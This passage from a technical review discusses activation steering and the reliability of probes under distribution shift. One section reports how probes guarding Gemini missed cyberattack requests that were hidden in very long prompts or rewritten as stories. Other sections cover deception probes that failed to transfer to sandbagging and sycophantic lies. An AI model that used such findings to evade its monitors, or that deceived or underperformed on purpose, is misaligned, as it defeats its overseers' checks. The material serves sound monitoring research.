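Dalili and colleagues also tested how well the support score *u* distinguishes TruthfulQA prompts from prompts in TriviaQA, GSM8K, MMLU and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The table gives the AUROC and the average gate value at *p* = 0.7.

| Prompts | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Average gate | AUROC, Mistral-7B | Average gate |
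|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.838 | 0.499 | 0.949 | 0.159 |
| TriviaQA | 0.899 | 0.305 | 0.917 | 0.251 |
| GSM8K | 0.978 | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | Below 0.001 |

As Dalili and colleagues acknowledge, the separation behind the near-perfect scores for GSM8K and MMLU reflects the prompt format as well as the task. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained five worked examples before the question, while the two factual datasets used the same instruction as TruthfulQA. The gate might be detecting the worked examples, which ordinary users rarely include. A math word problem without examples might produce an activation much closer to the reference prompts, and so receive much more steering.

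Two further tests would separate these explanations. One would present GSM8K problems in the TruthfulQA format, without worked examples, and the other would put five worked examples before TruthfulQA questions. If the gate opened on the GSM8K problems and closed on the TruthfulQA questions, it would be detecting format. Until someone runs these tests, the two factual datasets are the better guide to performance on real users' questions. The AUROC on those datasets is between 0.84 and 0.95.

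### Why a small change in the threshold ruined math accuracy

The nearest-neighbour gate works only within a narrow range of settings. In a single run of COBRAS on Llama with this gate, Dalili and colleagues varied the percentile that sets the reference radius:

| Percentile | Truthfulness score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 44.7 | 48.7 |
| 95 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| 98 | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| 99.5 | 69.2 | 11.6 |

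With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the gate blocks nearly all steering, even on TruthfulQA. Raising it from the 98th to the 99.5th allows enough steering on math that the model loses most of its accuracy there. Measuring distance to the 128th neighbour instead of the 32nd also cut GSM8K accuracy, from 47.5% to 25.9%.

This happens because the gate takes its reference radius from activations at the end of complete question–answer pairs but measures prompts that have no answer yet. Prompts lie further from the false-answer examples than those examples lie from one another, so even familiar prompts look unusual. The median TruthfulQA prompt falls at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the median GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd. A threshold at the 98th percentile happens to fall between them, and one at the 99.5th is above both. Because the gate is nearly all-or-nothing, raising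 the threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile moves most math prompts from almost no steering to nearly full steering.

A developer could not have found the safe setting from TruthfulQA alone, because the truthfulness score was still rising at the 99.5th percentile. Finding it required testing on math problems, but a domain check is supposed to catch unfamiliar inputs like these without anyone having to anticipate them.

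The right setting also differs between models. On Mistral-7B, the 98th percentile blocked most of the useful steering, and the truthfulness score rose only from 36.9 without steering to 42.7. The 99.5th percentile, which severely damaged Llama's performance, raised Mistral's score to 59.5 and left its GSM8K accuracy unchanged at 36%.

COBRAS's support gate avoids the mismatch because its reference set consists of prompts. On Llama, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the truthfulness score from 62.1 to 66.3 and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%, a much milder trade-off. The gate's formula also limits the damage from a poor choice of *p*, since a prompt with less support than every reference prompt gets no steering, whatever the value of *p*. Taking the nearest-neighbour gate's reference radius from held-out prompts would probably remove most of its fragility.

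Math accuracy also depended on how COBRAS measured distance. When Dalili and colleagues replaced angles with straight-line distances throughout COBRAS and recalibrated at the same coverage, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.5% to 15.1%, while MMLU accuracy did not change. They conclude that the gate using straight-line distance allowed much more steering on math.

The size of this drop is surprising, because the two distances should nearly agree when activation lengths vary so little. This may be because math prompts produce somewhat shorter activations, which can reduce their straight-line distance to the examples without changing the angle. The experiment can't confirm this, since it changed both the steering rule and the gate. Still, the result suggests that equal coverage on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee equal protection on unfamiliar ones.

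### Avoiding harm without predicting failure

GSM8K accuracy recovered because the gates turned steering almost completely off for those prompts. Any rule that recognised the prompts would have done the same, even a crude one that looked for worked examples. The recovery shows that the gates avoided harm on average, but not that steering would have failed on each problem they blocked. Llama still answered 15.8% of the problems correctly under ordinary, ungated steering, and steering may have corrected a few of its mistakes. A support gate might well have blocked the vector for a model's belief in its own answer, which helped on GSM8K despite coming from an unrelated dataset.

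The gate makes the opposite error on the factual datasets, where it allows steering that does harm. The researchers scored Natural Questions by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to an accepted answer than to a wrong one, which is close to what a truthfulness method should improve. Llama's accuracy was 67.1% without steering, 65.6% with COBRAS at *p* = 0.7, and 60.3% at *p* = 0.9. The questions were in a familiar format, and the gate still allowed about half the usual steering strength on them at *p* = 0.7. They are near the edge of the domain, where an operator most needs the gate's score to be accurate.

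An operator could test the gate by running labelled questions with and without the vector and measuring how well the support score ranks the answers that steering broke above the rest. Running the test separately within each dataset would prevent the score from succeeding merely by recognising worked examples. If the score did no better than chance within a dataset, it could still filter whole kinds of prompt, but a low score would not be evidence that steering is safe on a particular question.

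For now, the sensible design is to multiply a relevance gate by a support gate, as COBRAS does, so that an input gets full steering only if it both needs steering and resembles the fitting data. The exception is a vector that is itself a safety measure, such as a refusal vector, because turning it off on unfamiliar prompts may do more harm than it prevents. COBRAS's support gate also checks the prompt's activation before the vector changes it, so even with better calibration it can't detect whether steering will push an ordinary activation into a region the model's activations have never occupied.

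## Can steering itself push activations out of their normal range?

An input gate measures the activation before steering, but the later layers receive the steered activation. Suppose a trivia question's activation equals the average of the fitting data. Its Mahalanobis distance *D* is zero, so a gate based on that distance would allow full steering. If the steering vector has a Mahalanobis length of 2, steering at strength λ gives *D*² = (2λ)², which is 4 at λ = 1 and 36 at λ = 3. With ten components, 95% of familiar inputs have a *D*² below 18.3. The steered activation exceeds that threshold once λ is above about 2.1, even though the original activation passed the gate.

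### A straight push through a curved cloud

Even moderate steering can push activations out of their normal range if they normally lie along a curve. For example, if the undesired behaviour is at one end of an arc and the desired behaviour is at the other, the steering vector follows the straight line between them. The middle of that line is off the arc, where activations don't normally occur.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found such a curve in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it learned to predict further numbers with about the same mean and spread. When they kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve. They then steered activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. This was meant to change only the mean, but by the time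 the predictions reached a mean of 500, their spread was much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

Steering always produces an abnormal activation in one sense. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. But the theorem only rules out exact equality, so it applies to tiny, harmless changes as well as damaging ones. In practice, it matters how far the activation moves and how the later layers respond.

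### Rising perplexity and incoherent text

Rising perplexity is the usual sign of trouble. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text as it is steered away from deception. A vector derived from the last token of the prompt gave a perplexity of 5.23 at a strength of −0.5, 7.28 at −1 and 13.85 at −1.5. A vector derived from the model's responses gave 7.99, 48.17 and 276 at the same strengths. The response vectors did more damage and also steered less effectively.

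Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level. If they were about as long as the other vectors, this counts against the idea that leaving the normal range causes the damage. A random direction points mostly away from the few components along which activations vary, so a check on the residual would flag it. Many unfamiliar directions may have little effect on the later layers.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the intended effect of steering from the damage. Each prompt is paired with two matched answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. "Preference" is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and "utility" is the log-odds of their sum. If the first answer's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.19 and the second's from 0.10 to 0.01, preference rises from 1.1 to 2.9, but utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4 because probability has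 shifted to other text.

As Xu and colleagues increased the steering strength, preference rose almost linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Scaling up fine-tuned weight changes produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors.

The researchers explain this by proposing that activations normally lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers work less reliably further from it. Curves based on this idea fitted most of the data with *R*² above 0.95. That fit is weaker support than it seems, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and they assumed the surface instead of measuring distances from it. Utility can also fall because the model has moved to a different answer that is also good.

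The problem remains when steering rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane. Perplexity stayed low and stable at every angle in one plane, but in another it fluctuated and the model sometimes produced gibberish.

### How In-Distribution Steering sets the strength

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that the right strength may vary widely between inputs. It has to be large enough to overcome the model's existing tendency but small enough to avoid a collapse, and no single λ may achieve both for every prompt. In-Distribution Steering (IDS), from Vogels and colleagues, therefore computes a new strength at each layer and token:

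1. Sort prompts by whether the model naturally shows the desired behaviour, and record the activation at each prompt's last token. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages.
2. Pool the groups and keep the principal components that together hold 40% of the variance.
3. Within those components, compute each desired example's Mahalanobis distance from the desired group's mean. The 95th percentile of these distances is the limit ε, and the points within it form an ellipsoid.
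4. Apply the largest strength α that keeps the steered activation inside the ellipsoid.

The last step requires only a quadratic equation. Let *u* be the activation's position relative to the desired group's mean, and *w* the steering vector, both within the kept components. Rescale both so that the desired group has a spread of 1 in every direction, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ε. The steered activation is on the surface when ‖*u* + α*w*‖² = ε², or

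*a*α² + *b*α + *c* = 0, where *a* = ‖*w*‖², *b* = 2*u* · *w* and *c* = ‖*u*‖² − ε²

If the steering line crosses the ball, IDS uses the larger solution:

α = (−*b* + √(*b*² − 4*ac*)) / 2*a*

With two components, the 95th percentile gives ε² ≈ 6. If *w* = (2, 0) and *u* = (−4, 1), then *a* = 4, *b* = −16 and *c* = 11. The activation enters the ball at α = 0.88, is closest to the centre at α = 2, and leaves at α = 3.12. IDS applies 3.12, the strongest steering the limit allows, which leaves the activation at the far edge of the desired group, where it is not especially typical of that group.

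### When the steering line misses the ellipsoid

If the activation starts at *u* = (−4, 3) instead, the quantity under the square root is 256 − 304 = −48, so the equation has no real solution and no steering strength brings *D*² down to the limit of 6. IDS still steers, using α = −*b*/2*a*, which is 2 here. This moves the activation to (0, 3), the point on the line with the lowest *D*², but *D*² there is 9, which is still above the limit.

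The fallback strength depends only on the activation's position along *w*. At (−4, 30), IDS would still apply α = 2 and leave the activation at *D*² = 900. At (−40, 30), it would apply α = 20. IDS therefore limits steering strength but still steers unsuitable inputs, and it can steer a very unfamiliar prompt far more than a familiar one. A support gate would apply little or no steering to either of these prompts.

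A developer could set α to zero whenever the line misses. This would probably affect few familiar prompts. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread and differ only along the steering vector, then with ten components the line misses for only about 3% of familiar prompts.

Even with that change, IDS would not replace an input check. It ignores the components that hold the other 60% of the variance, so it could move the activation for a math word problem into the ellipsoid of truthful trivia prompts and count the result as normal. An operator needs to check both whether the prompt resembles the fitting data and whether steering has moved the activation too far, because an activation can pass either check and fail the other.

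IDS also derives its limit from the last tokens of prompts but applies it to every token the model generates. Activations in the middle of a reply may have a different normal range. This kind of mismatch made COBRAS's nearest-neighbour gate fragile.

### IDS against CAA and MERA

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with ordinary steering (CAA) at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, a relevance gate with a calibrated threshold. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising the share of desired answers from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. If steering reduces the number of desired answers, the score is negative, and its size is the share of desired answers lost.

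The table shows their results averaged over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first column covers seven datasets on which the model answers with a single token, and the other two columns cover three datasets with longer replies.

| Method | Score, single token | Score, longer replies | Perplexity, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
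| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

IDS had the largest effect, and its perplexity was only slightly higher than CAA's. MERA did nearly as well as IDS on single tokens but much worse on some longer replies, where the effects of steering can build up from token to token. Its worst result was on a refusal dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored −1.00 with a perplexity of 27.53, compared with 0.86 and 5.39 for IDS. In one reply from Gemma-2-2B, MERA's text began normally and then turned into repeated word fragments.

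The comparison put MERA at a disadvantage because Vogels and colleagues calibrated its threshold on a dataset of spam text messages and used that threshold for everything else. MERA's collapse may have resulted more from using the threshold outside the domain it was calibrated on than from the method's design.

IDS's advantage over CAA also depends on the task. On the refusal dataset, CAA at strength 1 averaged 0.84, almost the same as IDS's 0.86, and had lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8). IDS did much better on the other two datasets, where CAA often had little effect. This may be partly because IDS steered more strongly. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was about 1.5 to 4 times that of CAA at strength 1. But raising CAA's strength to 1.5 lowered its average score, so a higher fixed strength might not have closed the gap.

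The 95% limit is also a convention. When Vogels and colleagues varied it on Gemma-2-2B, looser limits gave slightly larger steering effects. Their main tests used each vector on its own task, so they don't show how IDS behaves when a trivia vector is applied to a word problem.

### Following the curve

The ellipsoid in IDS can't reveal a hole in the data, and neither can the chemists' distance to the centroid. If the data formed a ring, both methods would count its empty centre as normal.

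Rings occur in language models. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. Manifold steering moves the activation along a smooth curve fitted through these averages. They compared the path along the curve from one average to another with a straight line between the same two points, testing 50 points along each path.

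Steering along the curve shifted the model's answer from one day to the next in order, while steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. So with straight-line steering, halving the strength of a vector that works may give something quite different from half its effect.

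To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary answer probabilities and added up the distance from it along each path. Lower totals are more natural:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers used the known order of these concepts to fit the curves, and they tested only the next token. Nobody knows whether honesty or sycophancy has such an order, or what it would be. For such behaviours, a developer could check steered activations with nearest-neighbour distance, which detects holes, but would need enough examples to tell a real hole from a gap in the sample.

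### Does staying in range ensure the intended effect?

A steering strength of zero leaves every activation unchanged, so it has no effect. Methods that barely steer can therefore score very well on any measure of naturalness.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues. On the weekdays task, the curve was barely more natural than the straight line, scoring 0.1011 against 0.1014 (lower is more natural). At the end of each path, the target day was the model's top answer for only 29% of pairs of days. The top answer was a weekday at fewer than 5% of the points along either path, so neither method steered well in this set-up. It's unclear why these results differ so much from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.

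Oozeer and colleagues' own method learns distances between activations from the model's output probabilities. On weekdays it was both more natural (0.0085, where lower is more natural) and more effective, with the target as the top answer for 76% of pairs. On ages it was more effective, giving the target age a probability of 0.785 compared with 0.138 for the straight line, but its path was much less natural (0.531 against 0.188). The researchers think the other methods stayed close to natural outputs on ages mainly because they hardly changed the model's output.

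Oozeer and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair. Their method replaced all 4,096 components of the activation, while the other two changed only 64 and left the rest unchanged. Some of the difference in effect probably comes from the number of components changed rather than from the path. A fairer test would adjust the methods until they had the same effect on the target, then compare how natural their outputs were.

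## How far can a probe be trusted beyond its training data?

A probe's scores can stop meaning what they meant on the training data, as the trivia direction's scores did on word problems, even though a probe can't push activations out of range as a steering vector can. Larger experiments, covering thousands of probes and many kinds of distribution shift, show how much accuracy probes lose and give some evidence on whether distance from the training data predicts the loss.

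### Uncertainty probes under five degrees of shift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their benchmark, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and makes the training data progressively less similar to them. The best overall probe was a small neural network that takes as input a middle-layer activation averaged over the answer's tokens.

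They scored each probe by its prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they reject answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average correctness of the answers that remain. The area under that curve is then compared with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

PRR = (area for probe − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

Suppose a model gets two of four answers right, and answers are rejected one at a time. Perfect rejection removes both wrong answers first, so the share of correct answers among those left goes from 50% to 66.7%, 100% and 100%, which averages 79.2%. Random rejection averages 50%. A probe that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gives 50%, 66.7%, 50% and 100%, which averages 66.7%. Its prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is (66.7 − 50)/(79.2 − 50), or about 0.57. Chance is a PRR of 0, compared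 with an AUROC of 0.5, and a negative PRR is worse than chance.

The table shows the middle-layer probe's PRR on three datasets with short answers.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
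| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Sequence probability, in the last row, is the probability the model gave to its own answer. It requires no training data, so changing the training data can't affect it. On Llama, the probe beats it in distribution but loses to it under every shift. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 probes and hybrid methods on two models under four shifts. In the 88 resulting comparisons on short answers, a method beat sequence probability only once, by 0.02.

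The decline is uneven. On both models, probes trained on several datasets from a different task did better than probes trained on one dataset from the same task. Variety in the training data may matter more than a matching task, although Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their five settings also differ in answer length and difficulty. The main results come from one training run per probe. When they repeated some of these runs with five random seeds, scores varied more under larger shifts, but the overall decline remained.

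The size of the decline depends partly on how correctness is judged. The figures above use AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with the reference. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same Llama probe fell from 0.68 in distribution to 0.45 in the last setting, a smaller drop than the one from 0.63 to 0.32 with AlignScore.

A developer who picks a probe's layer and token position by held-out score on the training dataset gets little indication of how well the probe will work on a different task. Averaged over both models, probes on the last and middle layers had similar in-distribution scores of 0.52 and 0.58. After training on a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.05 and the middle-layer probe 0.25. Reading only the answer's final token, instead of averaging over the answer, lowered the score by 0.01 in distribution and by 0.16 after training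 on a different task.

These differences also help explain why published claims about probes conflict. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments and found that no two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. More than half tested only one type of shift, and 46% lacked a strong training-free baseline, such as sequence probability.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini show the same problem in a product. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, then tested them on attacks hidden among whole code repositories, in prompts that could approach a million tokens. The table gives the share of attacks that three probes missed.

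| Attacks | Similar attacks in training? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Long prompts | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |

The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. If a malicious request takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, which helps explain why the probe misses 99% of such attacks. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the request. The rolling-window probe computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the request's score.

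Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. A probe that took the highest-scoring token for each of its ten attention heads missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the rolling-window probe.

In this table, the presence of similar attacks in the training data poorly predicts how well the probe does. The attention probe missed fewer jailbreaks, which it had never seen, than ordinary short attacks. It did much worse on conversations, although it had trained on them. Some misses may also come from the threshold, because Kramár and colleagues set it using only short prompts. A probe can score long attacks higher than long harmless prompts and still miss the attacks if all its scores on long prompts are below the threshold.

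The best domain check for this shift is probably the simplest one, counting tokens. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, so an operator could send anything longer to another monitor without using activations. Chemists similarly check whether a descriptor is within its range.

Gemini's developers also tested a cascade, which passes a prompt to a language model when the probe's score lies between two thresholds. With the rolling-window probe, passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. But a cascade checks only the probe's score, not whether the prompt resembles the training data. If the averaging probe gave a long attack a very low score, the cascade would accept the prompt without consulting the language model. An operator should therefore also pass on prompts that fail a domain check, whatever their score.

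### Holding out whole datasets

A developer can estimate how well a probe will work on an unfamiliar source by training it on all datasets but one, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each dataset. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) did this on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 malicious and harmless prompts from 29 datasets. Its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 when all the prompts were split at random, but an average of 0.814 when whole datasets were held out. The best of five probe designs, an attention probe, reached 0.918.

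AUROC requires both malicious and harmless prompts, which only seven of the datasets contained. For the others, David and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed decision threshold of 0.5. Accuracy varied widely. MultiMax is a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens.

| Held-out dataset | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
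| xLAM (harmless tool use) | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| APIGen-MT (harmless tool use over several turns) | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| InjecAgent (attacks through tools) | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |

No probe had trained on the dataset it was tested on, and accuracy across the four datasets ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On APIGen-MT, every probe design misclassified at least 97% of harmless conversations as malicious. David and colleagues think probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features of each dataset. Several of the attack datasets involve tools, so the probes may have partly learned to treat tool use as a sign of an attack. The best design also differs between datasets, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing the probe with the best average.

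Resetting the threshold would fix only some of this. On the seven mixed datasets, the researchers used the labels to set a new threshold that flagged exactly 1% of harmless prompts. The linear probe then caught 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4% under random splitting. The rate ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo, which consists of attacks on AI agents, to 93.5% on SafeGuard, a benchmark for prompt injection.

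Much smaller changes can also weaken a probe. When David and colleagues added about three typing errors per message, the linear probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe read only the last token of the user's message, and the errors were mostly near the end. Misspelling France as "Crance" in a question about its capital rotated the last token's activation by 44 degrees, more than the average of 35 degrees between two unrelated prompts. A distance check at the same token could therefore reject a harmless question because of a typo that the language model handles easily.

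The remedy was to append about 30 tokens of fixed text to the message and retrain the probe to read the end of that text, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. Detection was then 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on messages with typos. The fixed text also raised detection on the held-out datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%, still far below the level under random splitting.

### The information survives but the direction changes

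When a probe fails on new data, the activations usually still contain the information it needs. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still perform well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. As with the word problems, the information was present, but its relation to the activations had changed.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Yoo and Skapars then trained new probes on each target dataset, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the role-play components contained most of the information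 needed to classify the target datasets.

Next, they looked for a subset of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. A search that used labels from the target datasets found sets of 8 to 15 components on average. With only these components, the role-play probe's AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. Using the same number of components with the highest variance did far worse on both datasets. Using the components that the original probe weighted most heavily also did far worse, and transferred about as badly as the original probe.

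This is a problem for Mahalanobis distance, because a component's variance doesn't indicate whether the component carries a transferable signal. A new input can be typical on every component while the probe relies on components that don't transfer, and an input can be extreme on a component unrelated to deception.

Other deception probes show a similar gap. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, with instructions telling Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive. Across ten deception datasets, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. Its highest score was 0.984, when the model had simply been told to lie. Its lowest was 0.374, on a dataset of lies under pressure, where it usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of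 the ten.

Natarajan and colleagues also tried 57 other pairs of instructions. They based 23 of these on a list of types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and included some harmless controls. The best single probe averaged 0.721, while picking the best type for each dataset gave 0.797. The second figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick the best type. In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The domain of such a probe therefore depends much more on the kind of deception than on the topic, so a developer can't establish that a new conversation is within that domain by checking whether it covers familiar facts.

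### Does distance reveal the limit?

Stacey and colleagues built the most direct test of whether an operator can use distance to decide when to stop trusting a probe. Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, combines the middle-layer probe with sequence probability and relies less on the probe as an input gets further from the training data:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the new input's activation from the training data.
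2. Rank that distance among the distances of the training examples, giving a value *R* between 0 (nearest) and 1 (furthest).
3. Give sequence probability a weight of *R* + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, and give the probe the rest.
4. Convert both uncertainty scores to ranks and take their weighted average.

The probe supplies half the score for an input closer than nearly all the training examples, 20% at *R* = 0.3, and nothing beyond the median training distance. The rule is very cautious, because if inputs like the training data have evenly spread ranks, the probe supplies only 12.5% of their score on average.

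The table shows PRR on Llama. The distance-feature probe is a different method, described below.

| Training data | Hybrid Back-Off, short answers | Distance-feature probe, short answers | Hybrid Back-Off, long answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Many others, including the same task | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One other, same task | 0.57 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
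| Several, different task | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| One, different task | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

On short answers, Hybrid Back-Off avoids the collapse in performance that occurs when the probe is used alone. In the last three settings, it scores the same as sequence probability to two decimal places, on Gemma as well. Practically every input must have been beyond the median distance, so the method had switched the probe off. As with COBRAS's gates on math, distance detected the shift, but the result doesn't show that distance could identify which of the probe's predictions were wrong.

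The first two settings are more informative because the probe still contributes. Compared with sequence probability alone, Hybrid Back-Off gained 0.09 and 0.04 on Llama. On Gemma it gained 0.03 in the first setting and lost 0.03 in the second. The gains are modest, and distance may not explain all of them, because averaging two different scores often helps whatever the weights. Stacey and colleagues compared two weighting rules, but both used distance, so it would be useful to test a fixed mixture of the two scores.

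The method fails on long answers because sequence probability is no better than chance on them, with a PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. Shifting weight to it therefore discards whatever useful information the probe provided. On Gemma, Hybrid Back-Off cut the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.03. A model can phrase a long correct answer in many ways, so the probability of one particular wording may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. An operator who distrusts a probe needs a fallback that works on the same inputs, and has to test that fallback separately.

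Step 4 is also hard to apply in practice because it ranks each uncertainty score against the whole test set, which an operator who answers questions one at a time doesn't have. The distance in step 2 needs only the training examples. For step 4, the operator could rank each new score against stored scores from a reference set, but this might behave differently. Longer answers usually have lower sequence probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so a reference set of short answers would make nearly every longer answer look uncertain.

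Feeding distances into a probe doesn't give it a domain check, because it still makes a prediction when the distances are abnormal. The distance-feature probe in the table learns to predict correctness from the Mahalanobis distances at each layer. It did worse than the middle-layer probe in distribution and fell to −0.15 when its training data came from one other dataset. A variant that adjusts each distance using a separate reference set scored higher in distribution, at 0.47, but fell to −0.11 with the same change of training data. Both probes learn how distance relates to correctness within their training data, and that relation can change on other data.

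Some earlier hybrids measured much the same thing as Hybrid Back-Off but used it in almost the opposite way. They relied on sequence probability for familiar inputs and brought in the probe for unfamiliar ones. When trained on several datasets from a different task, the two versions did worse than Hybrid Back-Off on Llama, scoring 0.22 and 0.24 compared with 0.57.

The layer at which an operator measures distance may also need tuning. *TrustMix* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect shift in image and text models, and reports that in deeper networks, averaging the distance over intermediate layers gives a better signal than using the last layer alone. In some of its experiments, 1% of the training data was enough to estimate the mean and covariance. But one of these used ImageNet, which has over a million training images, so the result doesn't show that 400 trivia questions would be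 enough.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

A developer can ask how much the right probe direction has changed, rather than how much the inputs have changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to train probes on five kinds of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Probes trained on one kind generally worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the user had asked the model to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

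The researchers then looked for a measure that would predict which probes transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets (*R*² = 0.56). Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98%:

similarity(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) × √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here *w*_A is the weight vector of the existing probe, *w*_B is that of a probe trained on the new domain, and Σ is the covariance of the new domain's activations. Because the formula uses Σ itself, directions with little variation count for little, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance and so emphasises them.

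The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Take *w*_A = (1, 1) and *w*_B = (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. The two probes give nearly identical scores because the activations hardly vary along the axis on which the probes disagree. The effect is stronger in real activations. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the ordinary cosine mostly compared weights that had almost no influence on the scores.

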